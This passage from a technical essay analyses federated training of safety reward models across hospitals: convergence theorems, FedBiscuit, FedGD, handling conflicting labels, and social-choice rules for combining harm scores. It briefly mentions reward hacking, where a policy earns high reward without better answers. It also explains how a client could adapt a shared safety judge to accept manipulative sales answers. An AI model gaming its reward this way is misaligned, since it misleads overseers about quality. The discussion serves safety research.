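The differences are normally small because the server sends everyone the same factors at the start of each round. With factors of (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9), the correct average of the products is 1.01, but the server gets 1.00 because it averages each factor before multiplying. Halving the drift in both factors cuts the error to a quarter, which is another reason to take few local steps.

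The clients can avoid the error by fixing $A$ at the same random values everywhere and training only $B$. The product is then linear in $B$, so the average is exact. Each client also sends half as many numbers, but the adapter is less flexible. Alternatively, the server can multiply each client's factors before averaging, but five adapters of rank 16 can produce an average of rank 80, which takes five times as many numbers to send back. The server would also have to see each client's factors, which secure aggregation prevents. Hospitals that want secure aggregation should therefore try fixing $A$ first.

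### The FedRLHF theorem

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan et al., 2025) gives a convergence theorem for federated training with human feedback. Client $k$'s reward for an action is $R_k^0+\lambda H_k$, where $R_k^0$ is an ordinary task reward, $H_k$ is the client's private human feedback and $\lambda$ is the weight on that feedback. In each round, every client trains the shared policy for $\tau$ local steps to increase its reward, and the server averages the results.

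Let $J(\theta)$ be the average expected total reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, $J^*$ its best possible value and $\theta_0$ the starting weights. With $K$ clients, $T$ rounds and a step size of $1/(L\tau)$, the theorem bounds the expected gap between $J^*$ and the value of the averaged policy by

$$\frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J^*-J(\theta_0)\big)+\frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K}+\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}.$$

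The constants come from the assumptions. A reward model would have to meet the same assumptions for its own loss before a theorem of this kind could apply to it:

| Assumption | Does a neural reward model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The curvature is at most $L$ | Yes, if clients train only a linear final layer on bounded inputs. For deeper layers or adapters, only while the weights stay within limits. |
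| The gradient is at most $G$ in length | Under the same conditions. Clipping enforces a limit but can change the direction of the average. |
| The random error and the squared length of sampled gradients have bounded averages | Under the same conditions. |
| The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds with constant $\mu$ | Generally no. |
| Human feedback is at most $H_{\max}$ in size | Yes for labels and ratings. A reward model's scores need a cap. |

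The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, $2\mu(J^*-J)\le\|\nabla J\|^2$, means that the objective is steep wherever it is far from its best value, so training cannot get stuck on a plateau. The Bradley-Terry loss violates this condition even for a single pair. At a margin of 5, both the loss and the size of its slope are about 0.0067, so $\mu$ can be at most 0.0033. At a margin of 10, it can be at most 0.00002, so no fixed positive $\mu$ works if margins can grow without limit. Fan and colleagues admit that the condition is strong for reinforcement learning. They argue that methods with smoother updates make it more reasonable, but smoother updates do not remove plateaus from the objective.

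The last term of the bound is a bigger problem for safety, because adding rounds or clients doesn't shrink it. In a task with a single action, feedback can change a policy's value by at most $2\lambda H_{\max}$ between the worst policy and the best. So once $L/\mu$ reaches 2, the theorem doesn't rule out a policy with the worst possible feedback. For neural networks, $L/\mu$ is usually far above 2. The bound is tight only when feedback has little weight, but safety training relies on feedback to shape the policy.

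The theorem also seems to leave out client drift. The proof bounds the effect of drift, then drops part of it as negligible for a small step size. At the theorem's step size, the dropped part is $(G^2+\sigma^2)/(2L^2)$ per round, which does not shrink with more clients or rounds. In the two-client example, with ten local steps and $L=4$, the step size is 0.025 and FedAvg settles at 0.74 instead of 0.8. Adding a thousand copies of each client leaves it at 0.74, although the bound falls towards zero when there is no feedback term. (Quadratic losses do not have bounded gradients everywhere, but here $w$ stays between 0 and 1, where no slope exceeds 4.) I would treat the theorem as a list of things that affect convergence, not as a guarantee.

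Fan and colleagues also ran two experiments, neither on safety. In one, ten clients, each representing a user of the film site MovieLens, learned to predict which films that user would rate four stars or higher. Average accuracy rose from 62.86% to 77.71% in five rounds. Fan and colleagues say this matches the theorem's $1/T$ rate, but five rounds are too few to distinguish that rate from others. The clients also used Q-learning, which the theorem does not cover. The rank correlation between predictions and a user's actual ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.61, so the model had learned very little about some users.

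In the other experiment, five clients, each with about 10,000 film reviews, trained the small language model GPT-2 to write reviews with a given sentiment. The average reward rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds, and federated training overtook centralised training after about 1,500 samples. These results come from a single run. A sentiment classifier replaced human feedback, as a rule-based simulator did in the first experiment.

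### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what experts do, so nobody has to compare responses. Hospitals could use records of how experienced clinicians handled difficult messages. Jiang, Hong and colleagues developed a federated version, F-ML-IRL, in *Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization*. Unlike FedRLHF, F-ML-IRL shares a reward model.

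Each client improves a policy for the current reward, using estimates of the future reward each action will bring (Q-values). It then changes the reward so that the experts' behaviour scores higher and the policy's behaviour scores lower. After each client repeats this for $T$ steps, the server averages both the reward parameters and the Q-values, since the reward updates would be unreliable if the policies had drifted apart.

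The step size shrinks as training goes on, in proportion to $1/(\text{steps so far})^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1. After $M$ rounds, Jiang and colleagues bound the average distance between the policy and the best one for the learned reward by

$$O(M^{-1}\gamma^{T-1})+O(M^{-p}T^{1-p}),$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the discount on future rewards. Their bound on the average squared gradient of the reward objective is

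$$O(M^{-1})+O(M^{-p}T^{-p})+O(M^{-1-p}T^{1-p}).$$

For a fixed number of local steps $T$, both bounds go to zero as the number of rounds $M$ grows. With $p=\frac12$, the slowest-shrinking term in the policy's bound is $\sqrt{T/M}$, so ten times as many local steps require ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Training may do better in practice, because these are upper bounds.

The theorem assumes that the reward function has bounded and smooth gradients, which a neural network has only while its weights stay within limits. It also assumes an ergodic environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. Irreversible harms break this assumption, because an agent that has deleted the only copy of a patient's records cannot return to the earlier state unless the environment resets. Finally, the method assumes that all experts follow one underlying reward, which is reasonable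 only for clients who agree about harm.

The proof also does not directly cover a neural implementation. In the proof, the server averages Q-values, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that with neural networks it would average the weights. Averaging a nonlinear network's weights is not equivalent to averaging its outputs, just as averaging an adapter's factors is not equivalent to averaging their products. The reward can also still be wrong when the gradient is zero, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

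In experiments with simulated robots, F-ML-IRL recovered a better reward than all the centralised baselines in 12 of 20 tasks. The baselines trained on a single client's demonstrations, which were of either medium or mixed quality. None of the tasks involved human judgments of harm.

### Did PluralLLM converge 46% faster?

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a model to predict how groups of people answer the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, using 60% of the groups for training and the rest for testing. They report that federated training converged 46% faster than centralised training and achieved alignment scores about 4% higher. Drift would hardly matter if that comparison were like for like.

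The 46% comes from comparing 634 federated rounds with 1,180 centralised epochs. Each group makes six local passes per round but only one per epoch, so the federated run used 3,804 passes per group, more than three times as many as the centralised run. It could still have finished sooner if every group had its own computer, because the groups could then train at the same time, but Srewa and colleagues compare only rounds and epochs.

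Srewa and colleagues count a run as converged when it reaches 95% of its own final loss, so the two runs also had different thresholds. The centralised run reached its threshold at epoch 1,180 of 1,300, which suggests that its loss was still falling when training stopped.

The 4% is an improvement in the average score on the groups left out of training, over four random seeds. The score compares the predicted distribution of answers with the real one. The printed formula gives a distance, for which lower would be better, so the paper presumably plots one minus that distance. By the end, the federated model had made six times as many passes per group as the centralised model, which alone might explain the gain. Running the centralised model for 7,800 epochs would make the comparison fairer.

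Srewa and colleagues also found almost the same fairness index for both methods, close to the maximum of 1. The index is not very sensitive, because it is still 0.99 when the standard deviation of the groups' scores is 10% of their average. I take the study as evidence that plain FedAvg can train a preference predictor on survey opinions, but not that it does so more efficiently.

### A lower loss, a better ranking or a safer policy

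A falling loss does not guarantee a better ranking. Suppose one reward model scores the safer answer higher by a margin of 0.2 in each of ten pairs. It ranks every pair correctly, with an average loss of 0.60. Another model has a margin of 4 in nine pairs and −1 in the tenth, which is about a suicidal patient. Its average loss is 0.15, but it gets the most dangerous case wrong. Drift can also reverse a ranking. If a pair's margin were $w-0.7$ in the two-client example, the model would rank the pair correctly at $w=0.8$ and wrongly at $w=0.60$.

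A flat loss curve can also mean that the model has learned nothing. In a small test with GPT-2 in *Vision Paper*, the loss of centralised DPO fell to about 0.42 in 50 rounds, while the loss of one version of federated DPO stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as for a model that cannot tell the two answers apart. *Vision Paper* attributes this to differences between the clients' reference policies, the starting policies against which DPO measures change. A reward model trained on pairs of answers needs no reference policy, so it avoids this problem.

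*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* proves that federated DPO converges, but only in the sense that the average squared gradient becomes small. The proof covers log-linear policies, and the paper says that neural networks would need further assumptions. It also claims lower bounds showing that local steps and differences between clients' data unavoidably affect the convergence rate. *Vision Paper* calls convergence bounds "entirely open" for versions that periodically replace the reference policy when clients' data differ and only some clients take part in each round.

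Training a reward model is easier if the hospitals keep the language model fixed and train only a linear final layer. The Bradley-Terry loss is then convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. A final layer with 4,096 inputs also requires very little data to be sent and has no adapter error. This model may be less accurate than one with adapters, but it would be a useful baseline. If the adapters do worse, the hospitals will know to look for a training problem.

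When labels conflict, even a model at the global minimum of the loss can rank responses badly. The fully trained FedAvg model of Kim and colleagues did no better than chance.

Training a policy on the reward model can magnify the remaining errors. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two responses, rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 become −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0 and 10. A reward model that scores two answers about suicide almost equally can therefore change the policy as much as one that scores them far apart, even though it may rank the worse answer higher half the time.

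Federated policy training also has a convergence problem. *Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on mathematics problems, giving more weight to clients whose rewards varied more and to prompts on which a client lagged behind the others. It claims convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point of the reweighted objective. Part of the remaining error comes from the reweighting and part from compressing the updates, so more rounds do not remove it. The analysis takes the rewards as given, so it would apply equally well to a policy learning from a bad safety model.

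The hospitals should therefore not stop training just because the average loss has levelled off. Every few rounds, each hospital could check how many held-out pairs the model ranks correctly in each category of harm, and send back only the counts. If accuracy on the clinic's suicide pairs is still rising while the average loss is flat, training should continue. If accuracy on those pairs is falling, control variates or fewer local steps are worth trying before anyone trains a policy on the model's scores.

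## When clients give opposite labels to the same response

Suppose someone asks a medical AI assistant what dose of a common drug is lethal. Response A refers the person to the poison centre, and response B states the dose. A psychiatric clinic labels A as safer because the person asking may be a patient. A hospital with an emergency department labels B as safer because its doctors need the number quickly. Neither label is a mistake, and a shared reward model can't agree with both, however well it is optimised.

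### One contested pair

Let a share $p$ of equally weighted labels favour A, and let $m$ be the margin of A over B. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the share of labels:

$$m=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When 50% of the labels favour A, the margin is 0 and the model scores both responses equally. At 75%, the margin is 1.10, and the model correctly predicts that three quarters of the labels favour A but ranks the pair wrongly for every client in the other quarter. More training rounds do not help these clients, because the loss is already at its minimum of 0.56. If the hospitals weight labels by the amount of data and the psychiatric clinic, with 2% of the pairs, is the only client that prefers A, the margin is −3.89.

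FedAvg with many local steps overstates support for the majority's preference. Suppose training changes only this one margin, 75% of the clients favour A, and every step has size 1. With one local step per round, the margin settles at the correct 1.10. With ten it settles at 1.45, which predicts 81% support for A, and with a hundred at about 2.4, which predicts more than 90%. The majority's copies barely move once they fit their own labels, while the minority's copies have to start each round at a larger margin to move the average equally far in the other direction. If the clients are evenly split, the margin stays at 0 however many local steps they take.

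A margin of 1.10 can also arise without any lasting disagreement. If every client picks A three times out of four, roughly at random, the model learns the same margin as when three quarters of the clients always pick A. Adapting the model to each client helps only in the second case, because in the first the clients all have the same preferences. The 66.53% agreement on safety that Dai and colleagues measured is consistent with both explanations. Two annotators would reach it if each picked the more popular answer 79% of the time at random, or if opinion were evenly divided on about two thirds of the pairs and unanimous on the rest. Hospitals could distinguish the two by having staff label a common set of pairs twice, some weeks apart. The disagreement is noise if nurses contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict nurses at other hospitals.

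Some conflicts come from missing context. The prompt about the lethal dose doesn't include whether a doctor or a patient is asking, so each hospital assumes its own usual case. Adding the user's role to the prompt could split one contested pair into two that the hospitals agree on. This takes little work, and hospitals should try it before any of the methods below.

### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a vote

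FedBiscuit, which Wu and colleagues proposed alongside FedBis, trains several selectors on different groups of clients. The server first trains each selector for 50 rounds with randomly picked clients so that the selectors differ. It then sends all the selectors to every client. Each client measures the selectors' losses on held-out pairs, and the server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest loss. Next, the server moves clients between groups until the group sizes differ by at most one, because a selector with very few clients could overfit to them. Each group trains its own selector, and the server regroups the clients every 50 or 100 rounds.

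The server labels pairs for training the policy by majority vote among an odd number of selectors. Wu and colleagues also hoped that the vote would reduce reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without giving better answers. A response that exploits a flaw in one selector may still lose the vote if the other selectors don't share that flaw.

The results on summaries were mixed. These are the policies' win rates against summaries that people had written:

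| Selector | Policy | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Gemma-2B | 86.69% | 78.45% | 73.97% |
| 0.5B | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.63% | 83.29% | 82.04% |
| 2B | Gemma-2B | 77.34% | 83.81% | 83.12% |
| 2B | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.22% | 91.32% | 89.93% |
| 7B | Gemma-2B | 82.56% | 81.90% | 79.31% |
| 7B | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.87% | 90.84% | 90.54% |

FedBiscuit did worse than FedBis in four of the six rows, and using five selectors never did better than using three. On question answering, the better of the two FedBiscuit versions beat FedBis in five of six comparisons, but by less than half a percentage point each time. With Gemma-2B and prompts from the Safe RLHF data, FedBis did better, with 4.58% against 4.03%.

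Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results on summaries to the annotators' regular meetings, which left little disagreement for the groups to capture. That is a reasonable explanation for the results with the 0.5B and 7B selectors, but it doesn't explain why grouping raised the win rates by 5 to 6 points with the 2B selector, which learned from the same labels.

Another possible reason is that each selector gets less training. In 500 rounds with five clients each, the single FedBis selector receives 2,500 client updates. With three selectors each receives about 830, and with five about 500. The averaging rule weakens many of these updates further. After the first phase, the server computes

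$$\phi_u^{\text{new}}=\Big(1-\sum_{m} p_m\Big)\phi_u+\sum_{m} p_m\,\phi_{u,m},$$

where the sums cover the clients in group $u$ that took part in the round, $\phi_{u,m}$ is the selector that client $m$ returned, and $p_m$ is that client's share of the whole federation. With 53 equal clients, five of them picked and three groups, these shares add up to about 3% per group. The selector therefore moves only 3% of the way towards its clients' models, while in FedBis it moves the whole way. If the code follows this formula, the 350 rounds of grouped training amount to roughly 11 ordinary rounds. The experiment would then test voting among similar selectors more than it tests grouping.

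Under voting, the policy learns only the winning label, so the minority has no judge of its own. The winning label can also lack majority support, although Wu and colleagues describe it as having that support. Suppose nine hospitals are divided into three groups of three, and each group casts one vote. If two hospitals in each of two groups favour A and no others do, A wins two votes to one with the support of only four hospitals. Grouping hospitals by similarity makes this less likely, but hospitals with similar labels overall can still disagree about one kind of harm.

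### FedGD: one shared model that each client adapts

Kim and colleagues asked whether clients with opposite preferences need separate models. In their balanced experiment, with four equal groups, ten local steps raised the FedAvg model's accuracy from 50.40% to 93.45%. No shared model could have done better than the initial 50.40%. On every pair, half of the clients preferred one style and half the other, so any model that doesn't know whose label it is predicting gets about half of the labels wrong.

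The shared model was nonetheless a good starting point. Models trained separately on each true group's pooled data scored 92.20% at first and 91.45% after ten steps. A single model trained on everyone's pooled data reached 52.15% after ten steps, and clients that started from scratch reached about 50%.

In Kim and colleagues' explanation of the difference, each client's copy has to learn two things to fit its own labels: what distinguishes the two responses, such as whether one is funny, and which one the client prefers. Averaging the copies preserves what they learned about the distinction, which is the same for all clients, and cancels the opposing preferences. The averaged model can still tell a joke from a plain answer, but whether a response is a joke has almost no effect on its score.

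The margins fit this account. The federated model's average margin on pairs it initially got wrong was −2.34, compared with −15.77 for the model trained on pooled data. Ten gradient steps can close a gap of about 2 much more easily than one of about 16. The steps corrected 91.99% of the federated model's wrong predictions and kept 94.01% of its right ones correct. The federated model's gradient also changed far less after a single step than the pooled model's did, so successive steps kept pushing in the same direction.

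Taking more local steps before averaging can help here, the opposite of its effect in the previous section. At the default learning rate, accuracy after adaptation rose as Kim and colleagues increased the local steps per round from 1 to 30. With a learning rate ten times smaller, most of this benefit disappeared. In the dissertation *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) found the same pattern after 80 adaptation steps. Clients should therefore take few local steps if they want one accurate shared model, but may want many if they plan to adapt it.

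#### Groups of unequal size

The balanced case is unusually favourable because opposite preferences cancel exactly. Kim and colleagues also tried groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, in which 30 clients preferred elementary explanations and 10 preferred PhD-level ones, while the split on humour stayed even. The best possible accuracy for a shared model was then about 62.5%, with 75% on explanations and 50% on humour.

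After 200 rounds, ordinary FedAvg reached an average accuracy of 61.80%, close to that ceiling. Its accuracy was 98% for one of the large groups but only about 10% for one of the small ones. Ten local steps barely changed the average, which was then 61.75%. The first step moved 96.74% of the pairs the model had ranked wrongly in the right direction, but their average margin was −27.02, and after ten steps the model ranked only 2.09% of them correctly.

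Changing how the server picks clients solved the problem. In each round, the server picked one client from every group and a fifth client at random. Accuracy before adaptation fell to 54.95% because the model no longer favoured the majority, but it reached 92.35% after ten adaptation steps.

A real server wouldn't know the groups, so FedGD, short for federated learning with group debiasing, finds them during training:

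1. The server keeps several temporary models and assigns clients to them at random.
2. Clients train the model of their group. Every 20 rounds, each client tests all of the models on its held-out pairs and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets the models to a common reference, so that no group's model retains what it learned from former members.
3. Halfway through, the server fixes the groups, discards the temporary models and starts a new reward model from scratch.
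4. For the remaining rounds, it picks clients so that every group has the same chance of taking part. It weights clients by their data within a group, but all groups equally.
5. Each client adapts the finished model to its own labels.

With four temporary models, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. It also worked with two, reaching 91.00% after ten steps, because its two groups separated the elementary clients from the PhD-level clients, which was the only uneven split.

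Much of the advantage disappears with longer training. FedGD needs 400 rounds, 200 of them to find the groups. When Kim and colleagues gave FedAvg 400 rounds as well, it reached 90.55% after ten local steps, compared with 92.35% for FedGD. After 80 steps the two were level, at 93.80% and 93.75%. The imbalance had slowed learning but not prevented it. A hospital can easily run another 70 steps on a small adapter, so FedGD would help it little, although the difference could matter on a phone.

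All these numbers come from a single random seed. In the balanced experiment, ordinary FedAvg scored 93.45% after 200 rounds and 92.45% after 400, so gaps of a point or two between methods mean little. The jump from 61.75% to 92.35% is far too large to be that kind of noise.

FedBiscuit reached only 66.90% after ten steps in the balanced experiment. This isn't clear evidence against grouping, because Kim and colleagues used FedBiscuit's published averaging rule, which would also slow each group's training here. The separate pooled models are a better test. They show that grouping by true preference can work well, though it was no better than adapting one shared model.

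#### Real annotators

The gains were much smaller on the preferences of real people. Kim and colleagues used 144,502 comparisons of Reddit summaries from 34 annotators, with each annotator as one client. These are the average accuracies with a 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Before adaptation | After 240 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 51.24% | 54.59% |
| Pooled data | 58.06% | 61.00% |
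| FedBiscuit | 59.12% | 57.06% |
| FedAvg | 60.82% | 63.00% |
| FedGD | 60.59% | 64.41% |

The test set had 50 pairs per annotator, or 1,700 in all, so the gap between FedGD and FedAvg is 24 pairs. The result again comes from one seed, and accuracy varied between annotators, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for FedGD and 9 for FedAvg. Switching to Gemma-2B helped far more than balancing the groups did, raising accuracy after adaptation to 71.47% for FedAvg and 72.35% for FedGD.

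These annotations come from the same project as those that Wu and colleagues used, so large, stable groups with opposite preferences were unlikely. Hospital staff might disagree more, but they are unlikely to disagree on every pair, as the simulated clients do. The results from real annotators are therefore probably better for estimating how much adaptation would help, while the simulated results show what happens on the few topics where hospitals take opposite sides.

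### Inferring what kind of client is asking

A third approach keeps one model but gives it a description of the client. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) represents each client by a latent vector $z$ of 32 numbers. A small encoder network computes $z$ from the client's preference pairs, and the selector uses $z$ when choosing a response. Adding a new client requires some labelled pairs but no further training.

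With little data per client, such encoders often learn to give everyone nearly the same $z$. To counter this, Koo and colleagues have each client compare its $z$ with those of other clients from the previous round and learn which of them to resemble. The server also sorts the clients into two clusters by their average $z$ and pulls each cluster towards its own reference point. This adds only 256 bytes of traffic per client per round, but those bytes summarise the client's preferences, and both the server and other clients see them.

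Koo and colleagues split the HH-RLHF data so that half of the clients held only comparisons of helpfulness and the other half only comparisons of harmlessness. They then trained a policy on the selector's choices and had a GPT-4o model compare its answers with those of the untrained policy. With Gemma-2B and ten clients, the method won 73.21% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96.34% on harmlessness, while FedBiscuit won 51.65% and 82.45%. With 100 clients, the method won 60.15% and 92.45%, and FedBiscuit won 43.44% and 76.05%. For clients that had taken no part in training, the method won 63.16% and 91.23%.

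An uneven mix of clients reduced the method's performance only a little. In a test with the smaller Qwen model and ten clients, only 20% of which held harmlessness data, the method won 87.23% of harmlessness comparisons, against 70.24% for FedBiscuit.

Each evaluation behind these figures used at most 30 samples, according to the appendix. At that size, a win rate of 73% has a standard error of about 8 points. The only judging prompt in the paper combines both qualities in one question, which response is "more helpful and harmless", so the two columns may not measure different qualities.

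The published formula also has a problem with opposite preferences, because the adjustment it adds to the selector's scores for options "A" and "B" depends only on $z$. Suppose one client prefers response X to response Y and another prefers Y to X. When X is listed as option A, the first client needs a larger adjustment towards "A" than the second. When Y is listed as option A, the second client needs the larger one. A fixed $z$ for each client gives the same adjustment in either order, so it cannot meet both conditions. During training the encoder computes a new $z$ for every pair, but it uses the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so it needs to know the label first. The paper also mentions a component that feeds $z$ into the policy's input. The selector would not have this problem if it used the same component. Otherwise the large gains need another explanation.

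For a safety reward model, the choice of data matters even more than the formula. The clients in this experiment answered different questions about different conversations, so they did not give opposite labels to the same response. An annotator who marks the more helpful answer has not said that harm is acceptable. If the data record which question the annotator answered, training separate models for helpfulness and harm, as Dai and colleagues did, resolves this conflict without inferring anything about the client.

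### When a judge of harm should adapt

None of these experiments had clients disagree about whether the same response was harmful, so applying the results to safety needs justification. Adapting the model to each client makes sense when clients on both sides have good reasons for their labels. A toxicology ward may want lethal doses stated plainly, and a youth counselling service may want more caution about dieting than a sports clinic does. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that such clients could adapt the shared model with few labels. Ten steps at the batch size of 16 used in their experiments require at most 160 pairs.

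The same result is alarming if the judge is supposed to restrain the client. A company's sales assistant might pressure customers into buying things they can't afford. If the company labels such answers as acceptable and adapts the judge, the judge will learn to accept them. Since the test labels also come from the company, an accuracy of 93% would mean that the judge's ratings match the company's. A common standard of harm can't depend on labels from the clients it is meant to restrain.

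Kim and colleagues want the shared model's margins close to zero, so that a few training steps can reverse them. That also makes the model easy to subvert, so a common safety standard needs wide margins on clear cases. Kim and colleagues' unbalanced FedAvg model failed at personalisation because ten steps corrected almost none of its errors, but a safety team would want that resistance to change in a model that rated harm correctly. Wide margins only slow a determined client down, however. The client can train for longer or replace the model altogether, so the shared safety model has to run somewhere the client can't change it.

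Leaving the shared model unadapted doesn't work where opinion is evenly split, because its margins there are near zero. It can't guide a new hospital that has no labels yet, and GRPO would turn tiny differences between its scores into full-sized training signals. Average accuracy may not reveal the problem. If hospitals agree on 90% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, a shared model can reach 95% accuracy with every error in the contested pairs. A margin near zero doesn't show that a pair is contested either, because the model may never have learned about that kind of harm.

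Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce users' harmful biases, and call for safety guardrails. They suggest that their method reduces this risk because it models harmlessness explicitly. But the method treats harmlessness as the preference of one type of client. A client with only helpfulness data gets a vector for helpfulness, and nothing in the method guarantees that its policy will stay within a limit on harm.

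A better arrangement would keep a common judge that no client can adapt and let each client add a local one. With cost models in which zero separates safe from unsafe, the combined cost would be

$$C(x,y)=\max\big(C_{\text{shared}}(x,y),\,C_{\text{local}}(x,y)\big).$$

The filter blocks a response if either judge scores it above zero, so a hospital can be stricter than the common standard but not more lenient. This would probably block more harmless answers, since an error by either judge is enough to block one.

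The toxicology ward would still have a problem if the shared judge blocked answers about lethal doses. The hospitals could leave that topic out of the common standard and let local judges decide, or they could add an exception for verified clinicians to the standard. They would have to agree before training on which topics count as contested, because otherwise a client could exempt itself from any rule by declaring the topic contested.

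## Choosing whose judgments count when scores are combined

Hospitals that share a standard of harm will still score some responses differently, and the server has to turn their scores into one number. The formula it uses is called an aggregation rule. Take the question about a drug's lethal dose again, and suppose that an emergency department, a toxicology ward and a psychiatric clinic score three possible responses from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable):

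| Response | Emergency | Toxicology | Psychiatry | Mean | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: states the lethal dose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Y: says which dose needs hospital treatment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z: gives only the poison centre's number | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The mean picks Z because the clinic's strong approval makes up for the emergency department's dislike. The minimum counts only the lowest score each response receives, so it picks Y, which no group likes much or dislikes. The median picks X because two groups like it, and the clinic could lower its score for X to 0 without changing the result.

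The result also depends on who counts as a group. If the emergency department joined as two clients with identical scores, the mean would pick X, with 0.70 against 0.54 for Z. The minimum would still pick Y, because a duplicate doesn't change any option's lowest score. A similar problem arises when one kind of annotator supplies most of the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a policy trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't optimise society's preferences.

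### The rule hidden in pooled labels

Training one reward model on everyone's labels applies a rule for combining their preferences, even if nobody chose that rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score, a measure named after a voting method. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The loss produces this ranking because, at its minimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give any response any reward, so a real reward model follows the rule only roughly.

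In the example, two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer X to Z, and two prefer Z to Y. A reward model trained on these labels would rank X first, although averaging the scores would put Z first. The labels record that the clinic likes X least, but not that it finds X unacceptable. Hospitals that pool labels can therefore end up with a different standard from hospitals that average scores, even if their staff hold the same views.

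Borda scores also depend on which responses the server generates. Suppose three hospitals prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. The server then adds C, a slightly worse version of B. The first three hospitals rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A now wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70% because it always beats C. Adding C has put B ahead of A, although no hospital changed its preference between them. Halpern and colleagues warn that this problem is likely with language models, which often generate many near-copies of one answer.

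If the server first reduces each pair of responses to a majority label, training instead ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. FedBiscuit does something similar, with selectors as the voters.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The example assumed that a 0.6 from one group means the same as a 0.6 from another. Reward models trained on preference pairs don't guarantee this, because the labels determine only the differences between a model's rewards for one prompt. Suppose the clinic's model scores everything 1 point higher, giving X 1.1, Y 1.6 and Z 1.95. The clinic's preferences haven't changed, but the minimum now picks X, the response the clinic objects to. The mean still picks Z, because the shift raises all three averages equally.

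A different weakness of the mean is that it gives a group more influence if its scores are more spread out. If the emergency department multiplied its scores by 1.08, the mean would pick X instead of Z.

In principle, preference labels fix the spread of a model's scores, because each margin between two scores corresponds to a level of agreement. But agreement is a poor measure of how much is at stake. If 75% of a hospital's nurses prefer a polite answer to a rude one, and 75% prefer a correct dose to a fatal one, both margins are 1.10. When the nurses are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the spread depends partly on how long the hospital trains its model.

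Standardising each hospital's scores, as Lu and colleagues do, treats a hospital that has seen only minor complaints as if it had as much at stake as one that has seen deaths. A better method would fix two points on every hospital's scale. The safe/unsafe labels of Dai and colleagues can set the zero, if every hospital defines "safe" the same way. To set the unit, the hospitals could agree on a few reference cases, such as an answer likely to cause serious injury, and score each of them −1.

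### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each member of a finite group of two or more, with ties allowed, and return one ranking for the whole group. If there are at least three alternatives, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

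- Unrestricted domain: for every possible combination of individual rankings, the rule returns a group ranking that is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if A is at least as high as B, and B as C, then A is at least as high as C).
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A strictly above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each member ranks A against B.
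- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

The Borda rule violates independence, as in the near-copy example. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but violates the first condition, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Averaging comparable scores avoids Arrow's impossibility result by relaxing his independence condition. Under that condition, the group's ranking of A and B can't depend on how members rank other alternatives or on how strongly they prefer A to B. Averaging still ignores the other alternatives but takes strength of preference into account, so the group's ranking depends only on the scores of A and B. The mean satisfies Arrow's other three conditions when they are applied to scores instead of rankings. With three or more groups, the minimum and the median do too,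 so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of the three.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for numerical scores if the outcome must stay the same whenever any group shifts or stretches its own scores. Avoiding it therefore requires some comparison between groups. Taking the mean requires a common unit, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same for every group. Taking the minimum requires comparable levels, so that the lowest score identifies the worst-off group. If each group's scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the current batch of responses, adding a response can change how the others rank. Scaling against fixed reference cases avoids this.

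Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a filter that only allows or blocks a response, because there are only two options. A majority vote then meets all four conditions. The majority vote would also allow X if the emergency department and the toxicology ward voted for it.

### Four rules tested on survey opinions

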